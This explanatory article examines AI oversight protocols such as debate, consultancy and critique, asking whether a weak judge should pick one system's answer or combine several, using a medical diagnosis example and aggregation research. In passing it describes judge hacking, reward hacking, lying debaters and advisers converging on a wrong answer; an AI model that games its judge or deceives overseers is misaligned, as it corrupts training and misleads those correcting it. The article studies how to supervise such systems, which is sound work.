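# Picking a winner versus combining answers in debate and critique protocols

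## How an oversight protocol turns two answers into one

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, uses to evaluate the work of stronger AI systems. These protocols are studied as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. In several of the best-known protocols, two systems disagree before the judge, and the procedure must produce one result. The judge can pick one side's answer, or the result can draw on what both sides offered.

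Human raters need help because developers use their ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the model for outputs that rate well. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound truthful. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can do. The human can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. The human cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be flawed too, and so may the reply to that criticism.

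Medicine already has such cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that solved 83% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, makes clear that the physicians were generalists. Still, a generalist who checked the system by working the case alone would be using the less accurate method.

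### Three ways to hear the evidence

In an invented case, a general practitioner has a patient with a cough, weight loss and swollen lymph nodes in the chest. A biopsy shows granulomas, small clumps of immune cells that occur in several diseases. AI system A diagnoses sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and recommends prednisone, a steroid that suppresses the immune system. System B diagnoses tuberculosis and recommends six months of antibiotics. B is right, but the doctor does not know that, and a steroid without antibiotics can let tuberculosis spread.

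Irving and his co-authors describe debate as a game in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Both systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and each system tries to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as something to test in each setting.

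In the clinic, A might point out that the patient's sputum showed no tuberculosis bacteria under a microscope. B replies that this test misses many infections and that the results of a laboratory culture, which takes weeks, are not back yet. The doctor may feel sure after A's remark and then change sides after B's. The debate should therefore stop when the debater who is behind has no further statement that it expects to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. The exchange also stays short because it follows one line of argument and leaves out most of what is known about both diseases.

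Experiments have run debates differently. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge first gave a probability for each answer. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then everyone spoke in turn. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, dropped the judge's questions from debate and fixed the length, usually at three rounds.

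In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. Michael and his co-authors introduced it as a baseline to show what the second debater adds. They had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time and doubled its word allowance so that the judge read about as much per round as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates an expert who may be misleading them and nobody challenges the expert. In a milder version, which Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway.

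The third format is proposer-critic debate, in which one system gives an answer, another assesses or attacks it, and the judge rules on the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic reads the proposer's solution and declares whether it agrees, and neither side may switch afterwards. Unlike an ordinary debate, this format leaves the judge without an alternative if the answer is rejected, unless the proposer gets a chance to revise. For example, if A proposes sarcoidosis and the critic persuades the doctor that A is wrong, the doctor has no other diagnosis to consider.

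### One disagreement, five endings

None of these formats specifies what happens after the arguments end. Selection means adopting one of the offered answers unchanged. Combination means building an output from several contributions, whether by averaging numbers, writing a new text or having the participants revise their positions until they agree. The patient's case can end in any of five ways.

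The simplest method is a verdict. The doctor finds B more convincing and adopts B's whole answer, both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. If B has the right disease but the wrong dose, the doctor adopts the wrong dose too. The advantage is that A had every reason to attack the plan the doctor follows, and a chance to expose its faults.

A doctor can also report a split, say 70% for tuberculosis and 30% for sarcoidosis. Michael and his co-authors collected judgments in this form. Both sides' arguments affect the number, and it records the doctor's confidence, which a verdict leaves out. At 70% it may be worth waiting for the culture before giving a steroid, while at 99% it probably is not. Averaging, strictly speaking, takes the mean of several such numbers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a variant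 called ensembled consultancy, in which the judge hears each side in a separate session and the experimenters average the results. Suppose the doctor gives tuberculosis 80% after hearing only B, and 40% after hearing only A. The average is 60%, but someone still has to turn that number into a treatment decision. If the rule is to treat whichever diagnosis scores above 50%, the protocol still picks a winner.

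A clinic with more than one doctor could hold a vote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had several judges read the same debate, choose an answer and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The result of a vote can depend on how it is counted. Suppose two doctors choose sarcoidosis with confidence 40 and 45, and a third chooses tuberculosis with confidence 90. A majority vote gives sarcoidosis, but adding up confidence gives tuberculosis, by 90 to 85. Voting is still a form of selection, because it combines the judges' opinions but under either rule the patient receives one system's plan exactly as that system wrote it.

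In synthesis, a model writes a new answer from the existing ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for long research questions in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. Three models answer independently. An analyst model then sorts their claims, noting agreements, conflicts, calculations and named sources, and drafts an outline. A separate call to the same model writes the final answer from the question and the analyst's notes, without seeing the original answers. For the patient, this could produce a better plan than either original, such as starting antibiotics and holding back the steroid until the culture returns. It could also produce a compromise that gives antibiotics and prednisone together. Rifampicin, one of the standard antibiotics, speeds up the breakdown of prednisone in the body, so the compromise has a problem that neither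 original plan had. No opponent can point this out in this workflow, because the combined plan did not exist while the answers were being compared. Wu and colleagues designed the system to improve answers, not to guard against a lying contributor.

Finally, the two systems might resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this. In each round, both systems look for the crux, which is the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Here it might be whether a negative sputum test rules out tuberculosis. Each system updates its belief based on the crux, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. The exchange stops when the answers match or the rounds run out. If the systems agree, the judge only has to verify their shared answer; otherwise, the judge must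 still choose between the two.

Convergence, the last of these endings, has features of both selection and combination. Under the rules of Jiang and colleagues, a system may only keep its answer or take the other's, so the agreed answer is one of the two originals. But convergence belongs with combination because the advisers reach agreement by revising their positions, and the judge no longer has a dispute to decide. The two systems can also converge on sarcoidosis, in which case the doctor hears no dissent. Jiang and colleagues call this outcome an "agreement trap". They assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which is a strong assumption about systems that need oversight.

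### The answer and the reward

So far the protocol's ending has given the doctor something to act on. It can also produce a reward, the number that training uses to make a system more or less likely to argue the same way again. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) similarly distinguish a training method that makes honesty the best policy for a model from a mechanism that catches a false statement while the model is in use.

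A judge's verdicts can shape a system without ever choosing an answer for a user. In the original proposal, debate is mainly a training exercise, and Irving and his co-authors note that once training is over, the systems can state their answers without debating.

A protocol can also use one rule to choose the result and another to reward the debaters. In the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge names a winner and states a confidence between 50% and 100%. The winner's answer becomes the result, which is selection. The reward for a speech is the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. A debater who loses by 45 to 55 therefore earns far more than one who loses by 5 to 95, although the judge has rejected both answers.

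Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, do something similar with a proposer and a critic. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human rater.) They run the judge eight times on the same exchange and average the votes. If six of the eight favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The averaging changes only the reward, not the proposer's solution. The reverse is also possible. A clinic could show its doctors a 70/30 split while training the debaters on wins and losses alone.

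So the question of whether a protocol selects or combines often has two answers, one for each use, and mistakes do different damage in each. If the doctor wrongly accepts sarcoidosis, one patient gets the wrong treatment. If the same mistake sets the reward, training strengthens whatever made the argument for sarcoidosis persuasive, which affects later cases too. Elasky and colleagues make the related point that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a deserved reward. Enough rewards for wrong answers can lead to judge hacking, in which a trained system wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right.

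### What accuracy leaves out

Experimenters usually measure a protocol by judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. When the judge gives probabilities, they normally count the answer above 50% as the judge's choice. Accuracy is easy to understand and is what a patient would care about, but it can be a badly misleading test of whether a protocol resists lying.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which a single adviser chooses an answer and the judge always accepts it. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, judge accuracy is 90%, which may well be higher than under a protocol that makes a weak judge think. But OpenTrust provides no oversight, because the judge would still believe the adviser if it started lying.

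Their alternative is the agent score difference: the score a system earns by arguing for the truth minus the score it earns by arguing for a falsehood. In its logarithmic form,

agent score difference = log(*p*<sub>true</sub>) − log(*p*<sub>false</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a system has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a system has argued for that one. These come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. The doctor who heard each system alone gave tuberculosis 0.8 after B's case and sarcoidosis 0.6 after A's. With natural logarithms, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29, so a system does slightly better by arguing for the true answer. A difference of zero would mean that it does equally well arguing for either answer, and a negative difference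 would mean that it does better arguing for the false one. For OpenTrust, the difference is log(1) − log(1), which is zero.

With the same doctor, accuracy can vary widely while the agent score difference stays fixed. If any answer above 50% counts as accepted, the doctor accepts whatever the consultant argues for. Accuracy is then 50% if consultants argue for the truth half the time and 90% if they do so nine times in ten. The agent score difference is 0.29 in both cases, because it compares the scores of the two arguments regardless of how often consultants make each one.

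In a debate where identical systems speak simultaneously, the measures mostly agree. The judge reads the same transcript whichever side each system is on, so the probabilities the judge gives the two answers must add up to one. A judge who gives the truth 0.8 gives the falsehood 0.2, and the difference in log probability is log(0.8) − log(0.2), about 1.39. A judge who puts more probability on the truth therefore also makes lying less rewarding. Comparing debate's accuracy with consultancy's is harder to justify, because consultancy's accuracy depends on how often the experimenters made the consultant lie.

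Accuracy has a second weakness when a judge approves or rejects a single answer. Suppose a proposer is right on 80 questions out of 100. A judge who approves everything scores 80% and catches none of the errors. Elasky and his co-authors therefore report macro-F1, the plain average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. This judge gets about 0.89 on the correct answers and zero on the incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

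The agent score difference has its own limits. Experimenters measure it by instructing current models to argue for falsehoods, and a model told to lie may do so less skilfully than one with its own reasons to deceive. It is also an average, so it can look good even when a few lies succeed completely; Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well. Finally, it requires a score for each system, which is easy to get from a verdict or a probability split but harder to get from a synthesis. If the final plan contains B's antibiotics and A's prednisone, someone must first decide how much of that plan counts as a success for A.

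## Choosing or averaging when advisers are honest

Two advisers can disagree even when both are honest. Psychologists have studied this simpler case for decades, mostly with numerical estimates such as temperatures, prices or next year's inflation. Someone receives two estimates and must either adopt one or average them. The designer of an oversight protocol faces the same choice, so the psychologists' results are a natural starting point, as long as the AI systems are honest.

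### Bracketing

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, and two advisers estimate it at 90 and 120. Their mean is 105, which misses by only 5, so averaging beats even the better adviser, who misses by 10. This happens because the errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the first adviser had said 110 instead, each adviser would miss by as much as before, but both estimates would be too high and the errors would not cancel. The mean would be 115, which misses by 15, halfway between the individual errors of 10 and 20.

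Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. If two advisers ever bracket the truth, averaging their estimates must outperform the average adviser, at least under the usual ways of scoring errors. Otherwise, averaging performs just as well as the average adviser. The review *Forecasting* (2020) concludes that averaging is never worse than picking one of two experts at random and can be much better.

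But a coin toss is easy to beat. A judge who can tell which adviser is better can choose that adviser instead of averaging or picking at random, and debate is meant to give the judge that ability. How reliably must the judge identify the better adviser before choosing beats averaging?

### How reliable the choice must be

Let *e*<sub>1</sub> be the size of the better adviser's error, *e*<sub>2</sub> the size of the worse adviser's error, and *p* the probability that the judge picks the better adviser. The expected error from choosing is

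*p*·*e*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*)·*e*<sub>2</sub> = *e*<sub>2</sub> − *p*(*e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>).

When both estimates fall on the same side of the truth (no bracketing), their mean misses by the average of their errors, (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>)/2. Choosing one estimate has a smaller expected error than averaging if the probability *p* of picking the more accurate one is above 1/2. For example, if the estimates are 110 and 120, and one misses by 10 and the other by 20, the mean misses by 15, while choosing has an expected error of 20 − 10*p*.

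With bracketing, the errors have opposite signs, and the mean misses by only (*e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>)/2. Choosing now wins only when

*p* > (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>) / (2(*e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>)).

For 90 and 120, the right-hand side is 30/20, or 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so averaging beats even a judge who always picks the better adviser. The same is true of any bracketing pair in which the larger error is less than three times the smaller. Choosing can do better only when the errors are more unequal than that. If the estimates are 98 and 120, the mean misses by 9, and choosing does better once *p* exceeds 22/36, or about 61%.

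A real judge does not know the truth, and so cannot tell whether a given pair of estimates brackets it. The judge may still know how often such advisers bracket. Say they do so in a share *b* of cases, while the sizes of their errors and the judge's chance of picking correctly stay the same throughout. The expected error of the mean is then (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>)/2 − *b*·*e*<sub>1</sub>, and choosing wins when

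*p* > 1/2 + *b*·*e*<sub>1</sub>/(*e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>).

With errors of 10 and 20, this reduces to *p* > 1/2 + *b*. If the advisers bracket the truth three times in ten, the judge must pick correctly more than 80% of the time to beat averaging, and if they bracket it half the time, even a perfect judge could not beat it.

In *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) built their PAR model from the same three factors: the probability of spotting the better adviser (P), the gap in ability between the advisers (A), and the redundancy of their information (R). Advisers who rely on the same information tend to err in the same direction, so their estimates bracket the truth less often. In the model, choosing beats averaging when the ability gap is large and easy to see, and its advantage grows if the advisers share a bias. Averaging does better in most other conditions.

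Averaging cannot remove an error that every adviser makes. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of AI judges that favour answers from their own model family. If only one judge in a panel of *k* has this preference, averaging divides its effect by *k*, but if all of them have it, averaging does not reduce it.

### What people do instead

Soll and Larrick tested the model on people who made an estimate, saw another person's estimate and then gave a final answer. Researchers usually summarise such experiments with the weight of advice, which is the distance someone moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the two original estimates. A weight of 0 means keeping one's own estimate, 1 means adopting the adviser's, and 0.5 means averaging the two. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022) pooled 346 results and found an average weight of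 0.39.

That figure could reflect slightly cautious averaging, but it could also come from choosing. Someone who keeps their own estimate six times in ten and adopts the adviser's the other four gives the advice an average weight of 40% without ever averaging. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits Soll and Larrick with noticing this problem, although it concludes that people advised by machines do average. When Soll and Larrick looked at individual answers, they found that people often chose one estimate over the other. In one of their studies, participants kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10.0% of the time, and landed near the mean, with a weight between 40% and 60%, only 17.5% of the time. In most of the comparisons, people who averaged often were more accurate than people who chose often.

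Part of the explanation is an arithmetic mistake. Larrick and Soll found that people commonly expect the mean of two estimates to be no more accurate than the average adviser, though fewer do so when it is easy to see that the estimates bracket the truth. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick told 96 adults about five people who forecast attendance at a film series, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked what error to expect from the mean of all five forecasts, 67 participants answered 30, which would be right only if the five forecasters always erred in the same direction.

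People also overrate their ability to spot the best adviser. Mannes and colleagues cite the economist Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. The researchers also had 80 students predict interest rates over 24 rounds using a panel of 11 economists, with a bonus for accuracy. Half the students could use either one economist or the mean of all 11, and they picked a single economist 80% of the time. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging the whole panel every round.

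*Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes ongoing research in which participants rated how far they would rely on four business consultants. Those who saw only the consultants' predictions were more willing to trust consultants who gave similar answers. But averaging similar answers gains little, because they rarely fall on both sides of the truth.

Only some of this applies to a judge who hears two AI systems, because such a judge often starts with no answer to defend. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining the estimates of others, even though both groups received identical feedback about past accuracy. A judge without a prior opinion may therefore ignore advice less often than the participants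 in most advice experiments, but will find it just as hard to identify the better adviser.

### Averaging only the best few

Mannes and colleagues propose a middle course, which they later named the select crowd. The judge ranks the advisers by past accuracy and averages only the top few, typically three to six. This leaves out the worst advisers, and it takes less skill than finding the single best one because the judge only has to identify some of the better ones.

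They tested the idea on 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people, and on about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made of six American economic indicators. The table shows each strategy's error as a fraction of the average individual's error, so lower is better. The small-crowd figures are averages over crowds of two to ten people.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
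|---|---:|---:|
| Mean of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best individual in the previous round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best individual over all previous rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd, ranked on the previous round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, ranked on all previous rounds | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Following the top individual was the weakest strategy in both columns, however the researchers ranked people. In the laboratory data, the mean of everyone beat the previous round's best performer in 35 of the 40 sets. The case for using a small crowd instead of the full mean is weaker. In the laboratory data, the two did not differ significantly on average, and a small crowd clearly beat the full mean only when the researchers ranked people on their full record and included about seven of them. Among the economists, three people ranked on the previous round were enough to beat the full mean.

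Small crowds work because the first few advisers bring most of the benefit. Jack Soll asks students to guess the value of the nickels that fit in a 1.5-litre bottle, which is $69. According to the Fuqua School of Business, a single guess misses by $45 on average, the mean of two guesses by $35 and the mean of three by $30. Two advisers can still be too few, as in the interest-rate experiment, where the mean of all 11 economists missed by 0.48 on average. Relying on the previous round's top two every time would have produced an average miss of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for the top three. In the version published in 2014, which covers 90 data sets, the researchers recommend a crowd of five.

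Advisers can be ranked by how much they contribute to the group's performance instead of by their past accuracy. One who is often right when the others are wrong can help the group more than a slightly more accurate one who repeats what the others think. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measured this contribution for 1,233 judges forecasting almost 200 current events. Weighting people by their contribution beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy.

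These methods require a record of earlier questions with known answers and a fair number of advisers. A debate has only two advisers, too few to form a select crowd, so the only option between choosing one and averaging both equally is to give them unequal weights.

### Unequal weights for two estimates

*Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* analyses a judge who has an estimate and hears another from an adviser. Neither has a systematic bias, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. Each person's error variance therefore equals their average squared error and measures their ability, with lower being better. The best weight for the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances.

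Suppose the judge's variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1. The best weight for the advice is 3/4, which gives the final answer a variance of 0.75. The plain mean and the adviser's estimate alone each have a variance of 1. If the adviser's advantage were any larger, adopting the advice would beat the plain mean. The best weights would still beat both, because even the weaker of two independent estimates contains some information.

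To weight the answers well, the judge must know the ratio of the variances. A judge who has it backwards, and puts 3/4 of the weight on the worse estimate, ends up with a variance of 1.75, which is far worse than averaging but still better than the variance of 3 from ignoring the advice. Smaller mistakes do less harm. If the judge's typical error is 1.5 times the adviser's, weighting still beats averaging when the judge over- or underestimates the difference in ability by 50%. Averaging is safer when the difference is small or hard to see. Choosing beats weighting only in the rare case where one side is far better and the judge knows which side but badly underestimates by how much.

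Larger groups have more weights to estimate, and the estimation errors add up. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, therefore offer a test of whether a judge has enough data to trust a weighted mean over a simple one. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, conclude that some weighted combination almost always has lower squared error than the best member's answer, even when the members are biased. They make an exception for cases where the judge can identify the best member with certainty, as in problems whose right answer someone can demonstrate.

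That exception matters for oversight because a debater may be able to point to the line where an opponent's proof fails, whereas nobody can demonstrate in advance which economist's forecast of next year's inflation is right. Debate is in effect an attempt to raise *p* close to 1 on questions where it would otherwise be low. If it succeeds, the usual case for averaging is much weaker.

Human judges may not weight advice well unaided. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw the answer and stated confidence of one of seven artificial advisers they met during the experiment, and then gave a final answer. The researchers compared each final answer with the best one possible given the information on the screen. People adjusted to the quality of the adviser, and advice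 generally helped them, but they lost a substantial part of the possible gain by relying too heavily on their own judgment. This happened even when they were given explicit descriptions of the adviser's accuracy and their own. The shortfall was especially large with the better advisers, which is worrying for a weak judge who oversees a strong system. The advisers offered no arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether a debate would have helped.

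### When there is no midpoint

All the results so far depend on how one scores a miss. A loss function gives each error a cost. It is convex if the cost of the midpoint between any two errors is never more than the average of their costs. The threshold derivation used absolute error, which is convex. Squared error is convex too, but it penalises large misses more heavily and so favours averaging more strongly. If *a* and *b* are the advisers' errors, with a minus sign for an estimate that is too low, then

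((*a* + *b*)/2)² = (*a*² + *b*²)/2 − ((*a* − *b*)/2)².

The left side is the squared error of the mean. The first term on the right is the expected squared error of a coin toss between the advisers. The subtracted term is positive whenever they disagree, so under squared error averaging then beats the coin toss even without bracketing. For estimates of 110 and 120, the mean has a squared error of 225, while choosing has an expected squared error of 400 − 300*p*. To beat the mean, the judge now has to pick the better adviser more than 58% of the time, up from 50%.

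An all-or-nothing score can favor choosing over averaging. Zonca and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it fell within 10 degrees of the true direction. Suppose one adviser is 4 degrees off to the left and another is 40 degrees off to the right. They bracket the truth, but their mean is 18 degrees off and counts as wrong, while choosing one of them at random would be right half the time.

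Many of the questions an overseer faces have no midpoint. For the patient with the cough, no disease lies halfway between tuberculosis and sarcoidosis. Holding back the steroid until the culture returns is only a hedge, and one of the two systems is still wrong. Similarly, if one system offers a proof of a theorem and another offers a proof that the theorem is false, splicing the two together proves nothing. The bracketing threshold does not apply to such questions because the judge has no mean to use instead, and choosing beats a coin toss whenever *p* is above one half.

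Probabilities do have midpoints, and averaging them can be useful. The doctor separately reported probabilities of 80% and 40% for tuberculosis, which is the right diagnosis. The Brier score is the squared distance between a probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The two reports score 0.04 and 0.36, or 0.20 on average, while their mean, 60%, scores 0.16. This improvement comes entirely from the convexity of the score. Bracketing plays no part, because the outcome is always at one end of the scale and two probabilities can never fall on opposite sides of it. *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports that the average of several judges' probabilities is generally better than the individual probabilities.

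The average can also be underconfident. Suppose two honest advisers start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that justifies 80%. Together their evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the mean of their reports is still 80%. If both had read the same evidence, 80% would be right. *Forecasting* notes that diversity among experts, which helps an averaged estimate of a quantity, can make an averaged probability worse.

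A better Brier score does not guarantee a better decision. In *Probability Contracts* (2026), language models reported the same probability in two formats. The mean of the two reports always scores at least as well as picking one at random does on average. But when the user could decline to act, for a tenth of the penalty for a wrong decision, averaging one model's reports led to slightly worse decisions than relying on a single format.

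A variation on the clinic example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true probability of tuberculosis is 83%, treating the wrong disease carries a loss of 1, and waiting for the laboratory culture carries a loss of 0.1. The doctor should treat immediately only if the probability is above 90%. One adviser reports 99% and the other 83%. A doctor who picks an adviser at random treats too early half the time, for an expected loss of 0.135. The mean of the two reports, 91%, has a better expected Brier score than a random pick, but it is above the 90% threshold, so a doctor who averages treats too early every time, for an expected loss of 0.17.

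## Guarantees when advisers may be correlated or lying

Whether a judge should average two advisers or pick one depends partly on how often they err in the same direction. The PAR model takes this redundancy as given, but a judge may have no way to measure it. Two AI systems trained on much of the same text could share unnoticed mistakes. Lying makes the decision harder because a liar can choose when to be wrong, so its past record is a poor guide to its next answer.

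Economists and computer scientists handle both problems by looking for rules with a guarantee. Suppose the judge knows how accurate each adviser is alone but not how their errors go together. Many correlations fit what the judge knows. The judge commits to a rule for turning reports into actions, and an imaginary opponent then picks whichever of those correlations hurts the rule most. The expected payoff that remains is the rule's guarantee. A rule is robustly optimal if no other rule guarantees more, so that it achieves

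*V* = max<sub>*σ*</sub> min<sub>*P*</sub> E<sub>*P*</sub>[payoff of *σ*],

where *σ* ranges over the possible rules and *P* over the possible correlations.

### Following the best source

In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2026), de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin imagine a health agency writing a guideline for a new Covid drug. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Giving the drug to a Covid patient is worth 30, giving it to a flu patient is worth −20 because of side effects, and withholding it is worth 0. One study found a cough in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients. Another found a fever in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. No study has recorded both symptoms in the same people.

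If the agency treats exactly the patients who cough, its expected payoff is ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5. Fever is evidence of flu, so a guideline that uses only fever treats the patients without one, for an expected payoff of ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. Neither payoff depends on how the symptoms are correlated, because each guideline uses only one of them.

Using both symptoms can give a lower payoff than using cough alone. If the symptoms were independent within each disease, the best guideline would treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, and its payoff would be 8.75. But suppose that, among patients without a fever, every Covid patient coughs and no flu patient does. Then the only extra patients this guideline treats, compared with the cough rule, have flu. Its payoff falls to 7.5, one point below what the cough rule guarantees.

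No guideline can guarantee more than 8.5, because under one possible correlation no guideline does better than that. Suppose that every patient without a fever has a cough, whichever disease they have. Patients with a cough and no fever are then mostly Covid cases, so the agency should treat them. Patients with both symptoms are split equally between Covid and flu, and treating them is still worthwhile because the benefit of 30 exceeds the cost of 20. The remaining patients have a fever and no cough, and most of them have flu, so the agency should not treat them. The best guideline is therefore to treat exactly the patients who cough, which yields 8.5.

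De Oliveira and his co-authors prove that in any problem with two possible states of the world and two available actions, the best-source strategy, which follows the single most useful source and ignores the rest, is robustly optimal. In their proof, the opponent chooses a correlation under which all the sources together give the judge only the options that each source offers alone and random mixtures of those options. A mixture's payoff is an average of its parts' payoffs, so it cannot beat the best part. If one source is strictly the most useful and every signal can occur in either state, every robustly optimal rule uses that source alone.

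The theorem still applies if an overseer discovers that two systems agree only because they share training data. A common origin can produce any correlation, so the discovery doesn't rule any out. Raising the stakes doesn't help either, since multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves the ranking of the rules unchanged. The theorem also extends to a judge who is unsure how accurate each source is. Such a judge should follow the source whose payoff is highest under the least favourable assumption about its accuracy.

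### Giving each decision to its best source

Suppose the agency also has a flu drug, worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient. A patient can receive either drug, both or neither, and the payoffs add up. Giving the flu drug to patients with a fever guarantees 8.5, while giving it to patients without a cough guarantees only 6.5. If the agency bases both decisions on one symptom, it therefore guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15, whichever symptom it uses. If it uses cough to decide who gets the Covid drug and fever to decide who gets the flu drug, it guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17.

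The combined plan is safe because each half still depends on only one symptom and the payoffs add. It can look odd for a patient with neither symptom, who gets neither drug even though both together would be worth 10 whichever disease they had. This doesn't lower the guarantee, because no such patient exists under the worst correlation.

For oversight, the example suggests a middle way between adopting one adviser's whole answer and blending the answers. A doctor could take the diagnosis from the system with the better record on diagnoses and the dose from the system with the better record on doses. The plan would draw on both systems, but each component would come from only one. The guarantee holds only if the plan's total payoff is the sum of its components' payoffs. A plan that combines rifampicin with prednisone violates this condition, because the antibiotic changes how well the steroid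 works.

When there are only two possible states, a problem with several ranked actions also splits into components. De Oliveira and colleagues give an example with three treatments:

| | Conservative | Intermediate | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient has Covid | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Patient has flu | 0 | −20 | −50 |

The agency can split this choice into two yes-or-no decisions, whether to step up from conservative to intermediate treatment and whether to step up again to aggressive treatment. Cough is the better guide for the first decision, and the absence of fever is the better guide for the second. Patients with a cough and no fever get aggressive treatment, those with a fever and no cough get conservative treatment, and everyone else gets intermediate treatment. This rule guarantees 12, compared with 10 for the best rule that uses only one symptom.

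With *n* actions there are *n* − 1 such steps, and the judge needs only the best source for each, so it never needs more than *n* − 1 sources. A source that is fairly good at every step but best at none adds nothing to the guarantee. In some problems, the judge can even ignore the source that would be the best one to have alone.

Hearing only recommendations never lowers the judge's guarantee when there are two possible states, but it can when there are three or more, even if the judge has only two actions. De Oliveira and colleagues construct a case in which two sources together reveal the true state, although each source alone would always lead to the same recommendation. A judge who sees the underlying signals gets a payoff of 2, while one who hears only the recommendations gets 1.1. The patient with the cough is a two-state case only if the doctor has ruled out everything except tuberculosis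 and sarcoidosis. If lymphoma is still possible, the doctor may gain by asking for each system's evidence as well as its conclusion.

### When every adviser agrees

With two possible states, some robustly optimal rule always stays within the range of the advisers' recommendations, so if they all recommend the same action, the judge takes it. A judge who knows how the advisers' evidence is correlated can have good reason to overrule them even when they agree. For example, if two advisers have independent evidence that each justifies 80% confidence in a diagnosis, their combined evidence justifies about 94%. If immediate treatment is worthwhile only above 90%, each adviser will recommend waiting, but a judge who knew that their evidence was independent would treat at once. A judge without that knowledge must allow that both advisers may have read the same test result, and so can wait and still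 keep the full guarantee.

Unanimity in this sense offers little protection against the agreement trap, in which two advisers converge on a wrong answer. The guarantee assumes that the judge knows how often each adviser is wrong. If both are lying, the judge can no longer infer this from their past accuracy.

### What a record of joint reports adds

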